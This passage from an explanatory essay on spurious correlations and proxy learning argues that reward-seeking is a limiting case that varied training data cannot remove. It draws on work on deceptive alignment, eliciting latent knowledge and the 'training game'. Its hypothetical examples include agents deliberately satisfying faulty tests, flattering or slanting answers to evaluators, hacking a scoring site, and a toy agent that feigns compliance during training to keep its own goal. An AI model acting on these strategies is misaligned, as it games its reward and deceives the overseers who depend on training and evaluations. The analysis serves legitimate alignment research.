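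A small example shows how a changing relationship can reveal a proxy. Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> varies at random, *Y* equals *X*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, and *X*<sub>2</sub> equals *Y* plus further noise. *X*<sub>1</sub> and the first noise each have variance σ², which differs between environments, while the second noise always has variance 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* from *X*<sub>1</sub> multiplies it by 1 in every environment. The best linear prediction from *X*<sub>2</sub> multiplies it by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.952 when σ² = 10 and 0.976 when σ² = 20. Because this multiplier changes, *X*<sub>2</sub> is not a stable predictor of *Y*. A standard regression on both variables still puts over 90% of the weight on *X*<sub>2</sub>, because it predicts *Y* more accurately in these environments.

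Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour was correct 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Across both environments, when shape and colour predicted different labels, colour was correct about two times in three. Δ is negative in this case, and relying on colour reduces the error in standard training.

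For the test, the researchers reversed the link so that colour matched the label only 10% of the time. The standard network's accuracy fell to 17.1%, while a network trained with IRM reached 66.9%. No method that relied on shape alone could have exceeded 75%.

In its practical form, IRM minimises the sum over environments *e* of

*R*<sup>*e*</sup>(Φ) + λ ‖∇<sub>*w*</sub> *R*<sup>*e*</sup>(*w*·Φ)‖², evaluated at *w* = 1

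Here *R*<sup>*e*</sup> is the average loss in environment *e*, Φ is the network, *w* is a number that multiplies its outputs, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is large when scaling the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. A network that relies on colour learns to be about 85% confident, which is too confident where colour is right 80% of the time and too cautious where it is right 90% of the time. Rescaling would reduce the loss in both environments, so the network is penalised. A network that relies on shape can be 75% confident in both and avoid the penalty.

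These results depend on the proxy being simple enough for two environments to expose. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with unlimited data from every environment, where some features have a fixed relation to the label and the relation of others, the environmental features, varies. If the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on environmental features, and there is a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the intended one. Photographs have many features that can vary, and datasets rarely come from as many environments.

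If the mixture is not linear, the guarantee is even weaker. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly as intended on the training distribution, but acts like a standard classifier in environments that differ enough from the training ones. Its accuracy is close to zero where the environmental correlations reverse. They do not prove that training would find this predictor.

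### Reusing features the network has already learned

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds images with plain grey. One network was trained on images in which every bird had its usual background, so μ(*D*) was zero. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94% on those with grey backgrounds. The network could tell the birds apart well, but it gave the background too much weight when it conflicted with the bird.

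Most of a classifier's layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these to reach a decision. *Deep feature reweighting* keeps the features but trains a new last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. This raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above Group DRO's 91.4%, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about level with Group DRO. The method needs group labels only for the small set, and retraining one layer takes minutes.

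The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks without this earlier training. They used joined images like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, with a handwritten digit as the easy feature and a second picture as the hard one. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, they could recover the hard feature from inside the network almost as well as from a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched the label, they could still recover the hard feature for the easier pictures, but much less well for photographs of cars and trucks. A few inputs that distinguish the two features may therefore be enough for a network to learn the intended one, even if they are too few to make the network rely on it.

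LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helped even when the new set was as unbalanced as the original data, which suggested that distinguishing inputs were not needed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the improvement to better group balance in the new set. Retraining on a set with the same balance as the training data gave no improvement over standard training, while a better-balanced set gave a large one. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis that the features of training images cluster by class in a way that those of unseen images do not. Two variants that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. One gives more weight to examples that the first network got wrong, which tend to be the ones where the proxy fails.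 In the terms used above, the benefit came from raising μ(*D*).

### Learning several rules and choosing among them

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces *DivDis*, which learns several rules that fit the training data and chooses between them later, whereas the methods so far all train a single rule and try to make it the right one. Suppose every labelled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Developers also have unlabelled photographs from the place where people will use the classifier, and these include cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis trains a network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head must label the training photographs correctly, and an extra loss term pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence.

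Independence works better here than disagreement, because a head that gave the opposite answer to another on every unlabelled photograph would still be using the same feature. In a set of 400 unlabelled photographs, with 100 for each combination of animal and background, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on 200, and one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Two heads that both classify by background agree on all 400, so the extra term penalises them.

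DivDis then selects the photographs on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Labelling a single photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the heads. In tests where the proxy matched every training label, DivDis with 4 such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels. Developers don't need to know the proxy in advance, but their unlabelled data must contain inputs that distinguish the proxy from the intended feature, and someone has to label those inputs correctly.

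### Searching for the levels where an agent does badly

For agents, developers can often generate new levels at will, so they can search for levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. The search can measure how badly an agent does in a level by its *regret*, which is the difference between the best return any policy could achieve there and the return the agent achieves. Low reward would be a poor measure because every agent gets low reward in a level with no solution. Regret is zero in such a level, and high in one where the agent could easily have reached the cheese but went to the corner.

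Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a program that selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest. While the agent follows the proxy, the adversary can fill training with distinguishing levels, raising μ(*D*) towards 1. The agent that ran past the coin would then lose close to 10 per level instead of 0.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, against a perfect adversary, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. This follows easily when the agent can see the whole level, because a perfect policy then has no regret in any level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε in every level, including those it meets only after training.

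Real adversaries are imperfect, so the researchers tested two. One stores and replays high-regret levels drawn from the training distribution. The other also randomly edits these levels to produce more high-regret levels. Each adversary used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate treats the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible return. The other computes the true maximum by solving the maze, an option that would not usually be available. The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

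In the maze with cheese in the corner, domain randomisation had needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones, but every version of the adversary prevented the failure at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The editing adversary with exact regret prevented the failure in all three environments at every positive share tested. It needed at least a few distinguishing levels to start from, because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the agent learned to go to the cheese even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

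In the third environment, a version of the keys and chests game, the editing adversary with the practical estimate of regret did worse than plain domain randomisation. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely got a high return in a distinguishing level by luck, so the estimate was based on too low a value for the best possible return and left out much of the regret. All three games are small grid worlds, and exact regret is much harder to compute for a task such as writing software.

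### What the methods need in practice

The best results on Waterbirds and CelebA come from researchers who knew the proxy and had plenty of examples where it failed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harsher conditions. In most of their nine image datasets, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a network. They measured accuracy separately in each group and averaged the results. The mean across the nine datasets was about 65% for the uncorrected networks, 69% after last-layer retraining and 71% after Group DRO.

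*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* reached about 84%. It uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's answer. If only the background changes, a teacher who knows the task confirms that the correct label is the same, and the altered picture is added to the training set with that label. The method creates distinguishing inputs for whatever proxy the network uses, without anyone having to identify the proxy first.

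The comparison favours this method in several ways. Bender helped to develop it, and the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, although it works better with fresh ones, and Group DRO started from networks that already relied on the proxy. The winning method brought no improvement on one set of tissue images. Still, the study shows how much the older methods depend on enough rare examples.

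The rare groups can also be hard to identify. When Delzer and Bender tried to find them automatically, by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the network, they could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. Some of their successes took so much tuning that they doubt someone who did not already know the proxy could have repeated them.

A network can easily memorise a group of eight images. In one artificial dataset, the uncorrected network correctly classified every training image in the rare groups but only 1.8% of new images in the worst one. Accuracy on the two validation images per group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it gives little warning of this problem. Delzer and Bender found that this made choosing between versions of a network unreliable.

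The problem gets worse with several proxies. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that each additional spurious correlation divides the data into smaller groups. Two classes and one proxy with two values make four groups, but with ten such proxies there are 2,048, and many of those would be empty in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

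New data can also introduce new proxies. Suppose the developers of the coding agent want it to stop trusting whichever file a bug report names. Real reports that name the wrong file are hard to find, so the developers write 200 themselves, and none happens to include an error log. The agent can now score perfectly by trusting the named file when there is a log and searching elsewhere when there is not. The developers have raised μ(*D*) for the old proxy, but the training data contains no distinguishing inputs for the new one. Held-out reports from the same two sources would not reveal the new proxy either.

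Mixed data can leave an old proxy largely in place. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tried to change this by training networks on copies of ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles. Kirichenko and colleagues report that, when texture and shape pointed to different objects, a network trained on ordinary pictures went by shape in 21.4% of cases. A network trained only on repainted pictures did so in 81.4% of cases, but one trained on both did so in only 34.7%. This may be because texture was still a good guide to the ordinary half of the data.

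### What the grader has to get right

More data, better weighting and better search help only if Δ is positive, meaning that the grader marks the proxy's answer as worse than the intended one on distinguishing inputs. Group DRO gives more weight to a rare group because the labels there contradict what the background predicts. DivDis relies on a person to label the cow on sand as a cow. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels will find ones where the agent ignores the cheese only if the reward is for reaching the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

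IRM can work with somewhat less. Overall, colour predicted the labels of the coloured digits better than digit shape did, but IRM could still reject colour because it predicted the labels more strongly in one environment than in the other. If the labels had matched the colour every time in both environments, colour would have been the stable feature and IRM would have kept it. For the other methods, Δ is zero when the grader scores the proxy's answer as highly as the intended one, and adding more distinguishing inputs then creates no pressure against the proxy.

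## Why more varied training data does not by itself remove reward-seeking

More varied training data can stop a coding agent from assuming that a bug is in whichever file the report names. Reward-seeking, where the agent does whatever it expects the grader to score highly, is much harder to remove this way, because as long as the agent's expectations are right, no other answer would have scored better on any input.

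### Comparing the scores on every input

Let *x* be an input and *y* a system's response to it. For a coding agent, *x* is a software project with a bug report, and *y* is everything the agent does before it finishes. Let *G*(*x*, *y*) be the score the grader gives *y*.

Take two policies with the same skills. The intended policy, π<sub>I</sub>, gives the response that the developers want. The grader-follower, π<sub>G</sub>, gives whichever response the grader will score highest, out of all those it could produce. The intended response is one of these, so on every input

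*G*(*x*, π<sub>G</sub>(*x*)) ≥ *G*(*x*, π<sub>I</sub>(*x*))

Let *a*(*x*) be the left side minus the right. This is the grader-follower's lead on input *x*, and it is never negative. If a training distribution gives each input the weight μ(*x*), the average lead is

Σ μ(*x*) · *a*(*x*)

Widening the training distribution changes the weights but not *a*(*x*), because the same process grades the new inputs. Neither the weights nor *a*(*x*) can be negative, so every term in the sum is zero or more. The grader-follower therefore scores at least as well as the intended policy on every possible training distribution.

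A policy that follows an ordinary proxy loses μ(*D*) · Δ in average training score, where μ(*D*) is the share of training inputs that are distinguishing and Δ is the average score the policy loses on them. For the grader-follower, Δ is zero or negative, so raising μ(*D*) has no effect at best, and at worst it increases the reward for following the grader.

The inputs that separate the two policies are of little use for training. On some, the grader is wrong, so the reward favours the policy that follows the grader. Others have no grader, so there is no score to train on.

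The inequality assumes that the grader-follower always knows what the grader will reward and can always produce it, which no real system does. It also concerns only responses and scores. A system that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other objective get the same scores if they give the same responses.

### A coding agent and twenty faulty tests

Suppose the developers train the coding agent on 1,000 bug reports, each with its own unit tests, and 20 of the sets of tests contain an error that makes them reject a correct fix. In the calendar program, for example, a test might wrongly require 1900 to be a leap year. An agent that correctly fixes the bug fails that test, while one that follows the grader passes by deliberately treating 1900 as a leap year. Over the whole training set, the first agent is rewarded on 980 tasks and the second on all 1,000.

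The developers then collect ten times as many tasks and make sure 1,000 of the 10,000 reports name the wrong file. The tests have the same error rate as before, and the errors are spread evenly over the tasks. The table now includes a third agent, which always edits the file the report names and is otherwise as skilled as the one that fixes the bug.

| Training tasks | Edits the named file | Fixes the bug | Follows the grader |
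|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, every report names the right file, 20 faulty sets of tests | 980 | 980 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 tasks, 1,000 reports name the wrong file, 200 faulty sets of tests | 8,820 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| The same 10,000 tasks with perfect tests | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The wider training set exposes the agent that trusts the report. The grader-follower's lead over the agent that fixes the bug stays at 2% of the tasks. Perfect tests would remove the lead, but they would only produce a tie. (These figures also assume a grader-follower that recognises every faulty test.)

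The grader-follower scores higher than the agent that gives the intended response only when the grader wrongly rejects that response. Tests can also be too lenient, for example by checking only three dates, but a real fix passes those tests too, so the two agents tie.

More careful sampling can make matters worse. Minimax-regret training searches for levels where an agent earns much less than it could. For an agent that fixes every bug, those are exactly the 20 tasks with faulty tests. Its regret there is 1, while the grader-follower's regret is zero everywhere. Group DRO would also give these tasks the most weight if they formed their own group. A developer who looked at them could notice the errors and correct the tests. That would be worth doing, but it would improve the grader rather than make the data more varied.

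### Verdicts as evidence

In another version of the argument, a learner weighs two hypotheses about what earns reward. The first is that the tests pass if and only if the agent has fixed the bug. The second is that they pass if the program does what the test files check for, even where those checks are wrong. Each hypothesis assigns 99% probability to the verdict it predicts and 1% to the opposite.

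On most tasks the tests are sound, and both hypotheses give the observed verdict a probability of 0.99. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a thousand such verdicts leave the odds unchanged. When the tests reject a correct fix because of an error that only the second hypothesis predicted, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by 0.99 to 0.01, or 99 to 1.

Suppose the learner initially assigns the first hypothesis 1,000 times the probability of the second. One mistaken verdict reduces this ratio to about 10 to 1, and another makes the second hypothesis almost 10 times as probable as the first.

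This too is an idealisation, because training adjusts parameters and does not explicitly weigh hypotheses. The mistakes also have to be predictable. If a test occasionally fails at random, the failure is equally unlikely under both hypotheses and favours neither. If the second hypothesis predicts an error that does not exist, the evidence favours the first by 99 to 1.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made a related argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience is consistent with two hypotheses, that reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. More ordinary experience will not distinguish the two. Holding a sheet of paper with a higher number in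 front of the camera would distinguish them, and the result would support the second hypothesis, because the agent receives the number the camera sees.

### The sense in which reward-seeking is a limit

As developers make training data more varied, they remove one proxy after another. If some bug reports name the wrong file, an agent that trusts the reports loses reward. An agent that tries to pass unit tests still earns reward on those tasks, but loses it if the developers add tasks with no tests, where a human reviewer reads the patch. An agent that works out what each grader rewards can adapt to the reviewer as well.

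If a proxy sometimes disagrees with the grader and loses score for it, developers can in principle find inputs where this happens and add enough of them to training to make the proxy a losing strategy. Only policies that never score lower than an alternative survive every such addition. These always include the policy of doing whatever the grader rewards, but they include the intended policy only if the grader never marks it down.

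Proxies can be ordered by the share of possible inputs that expose them. Reward-seeking is the limiting case of shortcut learning and proxy alignment because no input exposes a model that follows its grader perfectly. A real reward-seeker makes mistakes about its grader, so it is near this limit but not at it.

Reward-seeking also differs from ordinary shortcuts because it tracks the grader's verdict, which causes the training signal and is not just spuriously correlated with it. Changing the verdict changes the reward even if the code stays the same, and changing the code affects the reward only if it changes the verdict. In contrast, the hospital where someone took an X-ray does not cause the label "pneumonia". The two are correlated because of who goes to which hospital, and the correlation can disappear when the classifier is used elsewhere.

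Methods such as invariant risk minimisation look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Suppose a correct fix passes the tests 98% of the time in one collection of tasks and 90% of the time in another. Whether the agent fixed the bug is then an unstable predictor of reward, like colour in the experiment with coloured digits, but what the grader accepts predicts reward equally well in both collections. A method that found the invariant predictor would therefore favour following the grader, though this is an inference from how such methods work, not an experimental finding.

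### Knowing the training objective without adopting it

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2019, when they analyzed learned systems that search for actions to achieve an objective of their own. They suggested that developers might make such a system adopt the training objective by choosing environments adversarially from a very wide range. This works only if every objective that training could reach more easily conflicts with the training objective in some environment where following the training objective scores better.

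That condition is hard to meet. If the ease of reaching an objective depends only on its length in bits, the number of easier objectives roughly doubles with each bit added to the training objective's description. A training objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter alternatives, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion.

Even if the developers could meet this condition, the system would probably have some other objective for part of its training, and during that time it could learn what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for this information to enter the system. In *internalisation*, training adjusts the system's objective until it matches the training objective. In *modelling*, the system learns what the training objective is as it learns other facts about the world, and its own objective can remain different. Diverse training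 can encourage modelling as well as internalisation, because it makes the information more useful wherever the system stores it.

An agent on a grid of nine squares illustrates modelling. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, an update will replace its objective with reaching A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this goes to A during training. Extending training from two runs to 100 would not change its choice, as long as three runs without training still followed.

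They expect that, after enough diverse training, a system that behaves optimally will have ended up in one of three conditions:

- It has internalised the training objective.
- It has modelled the training objective and serves it only as a means to its own, which is deceptive alignment.
- Its objective has come to refer to its model of the training objective, so that it pursues whatever it believes training rewards.

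What Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment closely resembles seeking reward for its own sake. They count it as a form of alignment, but with the training objective and not necessarily with what the programmers intended. If the tests used in training are faulty, a model aligned in this way may try to pass them even when that means doing something the programmers didn't intend.

Deceptive alignment requires more of a system than reward-seeking does. A deceptively aligned system has to have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, and it has to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. A system that only wants a high score on the present task doesn't have to meet either condition. Both kinds of system need a model of what training rewards, and both can score as well as a system that has internalised the training objective.

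### True answers and answers that people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a similar pair of policies in a system that answers questions. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch the footage and supply the correct answers for training.

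The developers want a *direct translator*, a reporter that answers questions using the predictor's internal information about what happened. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the footage. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a convincing picture of it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

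If the developers train only on cases that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. If they also train on cases that people misjudge, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes. The coding example has the same two outcomes, one with perfect tests and the other with faulty tests.

Christiano and colleagues then consider richer training data. In their first proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and labels the result. Suppose the camera has 100 security flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates those observers now gives the wrong answer and scores lower. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, answers correctly,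 even though it would still miss tampering that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The second proposal uses AI assistants to teach the human labellers more about the world, so that they can recognise such tampering. But the predictor may have learned things that would take far more computation to explain to people than they took to learn. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people available would again match every label but fail to report whatever those people still did not understand.

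The third proposal is to find the model of the world that makes the best predictions and have people adopt it. But that model may not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond". People could then use it to predict the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was safe.

In the first two rounds, better data rule out one human simulator but leave a stronger one that agrees with the new labels. Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone are not enough in the worst case, and that the solution will also need an inductive bias or an explicit penalty that favours direct translation. Their argument does not show that training would usually produce a human simulator, because they reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. They say it is not obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator.

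### More kinds of evaluator

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra applied the argument to a model trained on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. The model, Alex, can do scientific research and understands in detail how people train it. Cotra says that a model *plays the training game* if it makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people who assign reward, and knowingly disregards what they intend when that earns more reward.

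Honesty and obedience can at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if Alex never meets a situation in training where it could realise that deceiving its evaluators would raise its score. A few such situations are enough to give the training game a higher score overall, as with the 20 faulty tests among 1,000.

Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay examine whether a greater variety of evaluators would help. The hope is that people with different knowledge and biases make different mistakes, which cancel out over many tasks. Suppose the evaluators are split evenly between two opposing political views, and each adds 0.1 to the score of an answer that leans their way and subtracts 0.1 from one that leans the other way. An agent that always leans one way gains nothing on average, so variety removes the reward for a fixed slant.

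But an agent that identifies the evaluator's politics correctly 80% of the time, and slants its answers to match, gains 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 per answer. Cotra expects that Alex could pick up cues about who is likely to evaluate it. Some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone and would not need cues. She grants that uncertainty about the evaluator might often make Alex more honest, but it would not make Alex stop trying to maximise reward.

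She reaches a similar conclusion about better-informed evaluators. In a caricatured example, Alex talks to nine-year-olds while twelve-year-olds judge its honesty, then to twelve-year-olds while fifteen-year-olds judge it, and so on. Alex would learn that someone better informed than its listener decides the reward. But it would also know that the sequence has to end, so it could act as if the best evaluators the company can afford were always watching. It would then avoid many lies but still tell the ones those evaluators would believe. She suggests that if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex with its finest scholars as evaluators, complete honesty would still not have been the best strategy.

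More varied training data might also strengthen reward-seeking. A few habits that worked before can get an agent nearly full reward on a narrow range of tasks, but Cotra argues that when tasks are very diverse and many are unusual, the agent does better by working out how to maximise reward in each one. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect further reinforcement learning to favour reward-seeking, because tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments.

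Cotra presents her scenario as a simplified thought experiment in which developers take only the most obvious precautions. Højmark and colleagues apply the argument to current language models. They write that more varied training data may not remove reward-seeking, because an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can be indistinguishable during training. If the reward-seeking policy correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it receives high reward, and training cannot penalise the strategy behind its behaviour.

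They add that training against a specific kind of bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeker what the grader rewards in that setting, so the improvement would carry over to fewer new situations. As preliminary support, they cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Højmark and colleagues apply the phrase "limiting case" to deceptive alignment rather than reward-seeking. A reward-seeker may do well on alignment evaluations, so a good result no longer separates reliably aligned models from those that will behave badly elsewhere. They call deceptive alignment the limiting case of this problem because a deceptively aligned model behaves perfectly during training and evaluation, then departs drastically from the intended behaviour in use.

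### When the reward-seeker misjudges the grader

Real systems do not predict their graders perfectly, and training penalises their mistakes. A system that follows its grader can therefore score lower than one that does the task as intended.

Suppose the coding agent tries to fix every bug unless it thinks the tests are faulty, in which case it submits whatever it believes will pass them. It recognises 10 of the 20 faulty sets of tests and passes them. It also mistakes 15 of the 980 sound sets for faulty ones and fails those tasks. It earns 980 + 10 − 15 = 975, which is 5 less than an agent that always fixes the bug. If it made only 5 such mistakes, it would earn 985, which is 5 more than that agent.

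More varied training data can penalize a reward-seeker that understands the grader only crudely, because new kinds of tasks come with new graders, which it may misjudge. Training might then weaken its habit of looking for faults in the tests, or it might make the agent better at finding real faults, which would also remove the penalty. The agent can also limit the penalty by departing from the intended answer only when it is confident the tests are faulty. If departing earns 1 when the tests are faulty and 0 when they are sound, and a real fix earns the reverse, departing has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a fault is above one half. A well-calibrated agent that follows this rule never does worse on average than if it always gave a real fix.

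Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that current models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards. They set these cases aside because a model can misapply any target, including the one its developers intend, and because further training usually reduces such errors.

### Misleading cues about the grader

Developers could also try to make reward-seeking fail by including false information about the grader in much of the training data. For instance, the o3 checkpoint that gave an even number instead of an odd one relied on stray metadata about a grader. Its developers could add many prompts with such metadata and reward the model for doing what the user asked.

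Imagine 100 prompts of this kind. In 95 of them the metadata are false, and in the other 5 they are accurate and the grader does reward the even number. A model that follows the metadata earns 5, and one that gives the odd number the user asks for earns 95, so training strongly favours the second. But the metadata were only a proxy for the grader, and the false cues removed only that proxy. A model that predicts the real grader also learns to disregard the metadata. If it cannot tell when they are accurate, its best guess is always an odd number, and it earns 95 as well. If it can tell, it earns 100.

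Traps are a more elaborate form of this remedy. In an example from Cold Takes, researchers give Alex an apparent chance to hack the website where evaluators enter their scores. They penalize it heavily for hacking the site and reward it for leaving the site alone or checking with a person.

Let *p* be the probability that such an opportunity is a trap. If a successful hack raises the reward by 1 and falling for a trap costs 9, hacking pays on average only when

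(1 − *p*) · 1 > *p* · 9

which means that *p* must be below 10%. If half of the opportunities are traps and the model cannot tell which, a reward-seeker will leave them all alone. This is a real benefit, and Cotra expects that it would prevent some hacks that would have succeeded.

This protection fails when the model can tell a trap from a real opportunity. For example, a model that has done a great deal of research may discover a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that it is confident no person has. It can then infer that nobody planted the flaw as a trap. Punishing hacks that are discovered later has a similar weakness. Cotra argues that the model would learn to avoid hacks that people might plausibly discover and penalise, and would come to pursue the reward that remains on record after all corrections.

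Misleading cues make the grader's errors harder to predict or exploit, which reduces the lead *a*(*x*). If they succeed completely, the system can do no better than give the intended response on every training input. It then behaves in training exactly as the developers want and scores the same as the intended policy.

### The cost of thinking about the grader

A system that reasons about its grader has to use computation to do so, which could lead training to favour the intended policy when both score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptively aligned system has to work out what the training objective is, which a system that has internalised the objective does not need to do. The deceptively aligned system also has to look for chances to pursue its own goal. These extra tasks put it at a disadvantage if training rewards speed or limits the available computation.

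In the coding example, following the grader earns an extra 0.02 per task on average, but the agent also loses some reward because thinking about the grader leaves less time for the bug. If it loses 0.03 per task, it earns less than an agent that just fixes the bug, while if it loses only 0.001, it still earns more. With perfect tests, following the grader earns nothing extra, so any loss favours the agent that fixes the bug.

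It is unclear how much extra computation reward-seeking needs in practice. Hubinger and colleagues think it could be small compared with the computation needed to solve a complex task. They also warn that training might settle on a slightly wasteful system if no small change to it would improve the score. The intended policy may not need less computation either, because working out what a user wants can take a lot of thought, sometimes more than seeing what a test file checks.

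Christiano and colleagues examine a penalty on the computation used by the reporter in their vault example. The human simulator must compute what a person would conclude from the footage, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, so the penalty seems to favour the translator. But if the predictor's model of the world is enormous and very unlike a person's, translating even a simple fact may require checking a huge number of the model's elements, while simulating a person takes no more computation than before. They do not rule out that a carefully designed dataset could make the penalty work, and they regard it as more promising than the penalties they had considered earlier.

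Another group of proposals gives the reporter additional tasks that involve predicting people, in order to detect a human simulator by how easily developers can adapt it to them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to other tasks. Scrambling adds complexity, but if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler and faster than the direct translator.

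### What a tie leaves open

Even without any penalty, the inequality shows only that a perfect grader-follower is not at a disadvantage in training score, not that training will produce one. When the grader is right on every training input, the intended policy scores just as well, as does any other policy that gives the same responses on those inputs. Consistently high scores are therefore equally good evidence for each of them. Cotra believes that training would still be more likely to produce a model that plays the training game when policies tie, but she does not defend that claim in her essay.

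When the grader makes predictable mistakes, an agent that follows the grader scores higher, but training may still not produce such an agent. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs, and the agent may never have submitted a deliberately wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test. The extra reward can also be too small to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about proxies allows training to stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. Here, the same allowance can work against reward-seeking. If ε is 0.02 or more, training on the 1,000 coding tasks can end with an agent that fixes every bug and forgoes the 20 points.

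## What decides whether training produces a reward-seeker

Whether training produces a reward-seeker depends on how often the system already reasons about reward and how much reward that reasoning gets compared with the alternatives. It also depends on how much each reward affects behaviour on other tasks, which is why more varied training data can favour reward-seeking.

### Reward as reinforcement

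Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the common assumption that a capable enough agent would pursue reward because reinforcement learning maximises reward. He writes that in many set-ups, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his example, reward strengthens an imaginary robot's habit of reaching for trash.

The mathematics of simple training methods fits this description. In a method called REINFORCE, an agent observes *o*, takes action *a* and earns reward *R*. The algorithm then changes the agent's parameters θ by

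η · *R* · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*)

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*) is the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> gives the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability, and η sets the step size. *R* only scales the change, which is zero when *R* is 0, so the agent doesn't need any concept of *R*.

*Reward is not the optimization target* is about the "reward optimizer", which Turner defines as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A coding agent of this kind would rather raise its recorded score and leave the bug in place than fix the bug for no score. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward, whereas reward-seeking requires a representation of the grader. In 2023 Turner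 added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without planning through a model of the environment.

He also argued that for reward to become an agent's main goal, the agent would probably have to start pursuing it early in training. But an agent that starts out knowing nothing has no concept of reward at that stage, so training will strengthen other motives first. People likewise come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

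### What Turner and his critics concede

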